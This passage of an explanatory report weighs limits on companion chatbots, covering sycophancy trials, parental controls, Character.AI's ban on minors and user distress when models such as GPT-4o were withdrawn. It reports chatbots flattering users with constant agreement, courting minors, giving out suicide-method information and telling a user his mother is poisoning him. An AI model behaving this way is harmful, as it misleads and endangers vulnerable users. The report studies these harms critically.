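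The trial cannot show which feature mattered, because the chatbot's humour, simulated emotion and talk about itself all changed together. It also did not test romance. Another experiment, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), made a chatbot's design and conversation more human-like for some of 2,400 people. Those people rated it as more human-like but no more conscious, so a friendly manner alone may not mislead people the way claims of feeling do. Operators could reasonably ban chatbots from claiming to have feelings while still allowing them to be friendly.

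A ban on romance between chatbots and minors does not require a trial first, because adults would not accept a human stranger courting a 13-year-old by text. The ban is also feasible, since a written instruction in SAFE-Teen prevented most failures to keep romantic and sexual boundaries.

### Less sycophantic training

Reducing sycophancy changes what the chatbot says, so it could help even someone who uses the chatbot for ten minutes. It also has the most direct evidence of any limit discussed here. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day, and it either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them.

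By the end of the study, people who used the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. Their lower satisfaction seems to come from comparing their friends with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as well understood without the effort.

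A fifth of a point is small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. But the chatbots kept no memory between conversations and all used the same tone, so the trial isolates the effect of agreement better than most studies do. The result supports neutral replies over flattering ones, though the trial included only adults and lasted three weeks. No one has run such a trial with people prone to delusions, who may benefit most from neutral replies.

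The obstacle is that many users will choose the agreeable style if operators let them. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Operators could let people choose a warm tone without letting them choose constant agreement.

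### Parental controls

OpenAI's parental controls let a parent set hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT and turn off memory or voice. The teenager can unlink their account from the parent's, but the parent receives a notice. No study appears to have compared teenagers whose parents use these controls with similar teenagers whose parents do not.

Low uptake may be the biggest weakness of parental controls. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022, and that few of their parents had changed any settings. Parents who do not know that their child talks to a chatbot will not look for its controls, and those who do look are probably already attentive. Protective defaults matter more because they also cover children whose parents do not use the controls. However, the defaults still have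 to work, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas of OpenAI's version for teenagers.

### Character.AI's exclusion of minors

Barring minors from open-ended chat is the broadest limit, because children cannot become attached to a character they never talk to. Character.AI phased in its ban over about four weeks in late 2025, and said it would gradually lower minors' daily limit from two hours during that time. Nolan reports that the company planned to let minors make videos, stories and streams with characters instead.

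Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would check ages. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get in by giving a false age. Character.AI does not appear to have published how many minors left, how many evaded the rule or what they did next.

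The exclusion is still easier to defend on Character.AI than it would be on ChatGPT. In Liao and colleagues' tests, companion products gave harmful replies far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A teenager also loses less by giving up role-play than by giving up a homework tool. But some teenagers had relied on these characters to cope, and the rule took away that support without replacing it.

### When companions change or disappear

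OpenAI suddenly removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for a pattern across 30 such changes to 19 services between February 2023 and May 2026, including the removal of GPT-4o and Character.AI's exclusion of minors. Half were made for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of the 30 changes, the researchers used software to label signs of distress in 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities devoted to the chatbots. They compared the 90 days before each change with the two weeks after it, and used three unrelated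 communities to account for wider trends.

On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% when a change took effect, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 11%, but the range of plausible values includes no change. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11% increase in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%.

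The type of change mattered more. When a change removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or romantic role-play, the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 46% more than after other changes. When the company offered no practical help, such as a way to save conversations or keep using the old version for a while, the odds of expressing loneliness rose by 49% more. Only eight of the 30 changes came with such help.

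These figures describe communities rather than patients. Distressed people may post more after a change while contented people stay silent, and software trained on support forums may misread a post about a companion's "death". Do and colleagues also included most events only if users had complained publicly, which favours changes that went badly. With 19 events, they could not reliably separate the effects of different features of a change.

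The study also cannot show that the changes were mistakes. It captured people's distress at a loss, but two weeks was too short to see whether they later slept better or saw more of their friends. Expressions of stress had begun to ease slightly by the end of that period.

### Phasing limits in

Warning people before a chatbot changes or a conversation ends appears to help. Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they knew in advance that an immersive conversation with an AI would end, especially if they were strongly attached. In the Reddit data, expressions of depression grew faster after changes made without adequate notice, although the initial shock was not clearly larger.

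A gradual change can also prolong the trouble if users think they can reverse it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of companion users' online communities, found that people who blamed the company and believed a change was reversible could get stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. Closure was easier when users had started the ending themselves and it was clearly final. These findings suggest that OpenAI's reversal over GPT-4o helped users in August but may have made February harder for them. Character.AI's four-week reduction with a fixed end date was closer to what this research recommends, although nobody has compared such a reduction with a sudden stop.

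Operators could avoid much of the problem by applying new limits to new accounts first, since those users have not yet formed a relationship with the chatbot. Existing users should get a firm date for the change, a copy of their conversations and, if the limit is on time, a cap that falls each week. A companion chatbot could use those weeks to encourage contact with particular people the user has mentioned. Operators could also start the reduction for different users on randomly chosen dates a few weeks apart, which would provide the missing comparison at almost no cost.

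Operators should fix some faults without waiting for any of this. If a chatbot gives out information about suicide methods or tells a user that his mother is poisoning him, the operator should stop it the same day and offer support to anyone the change upsets.
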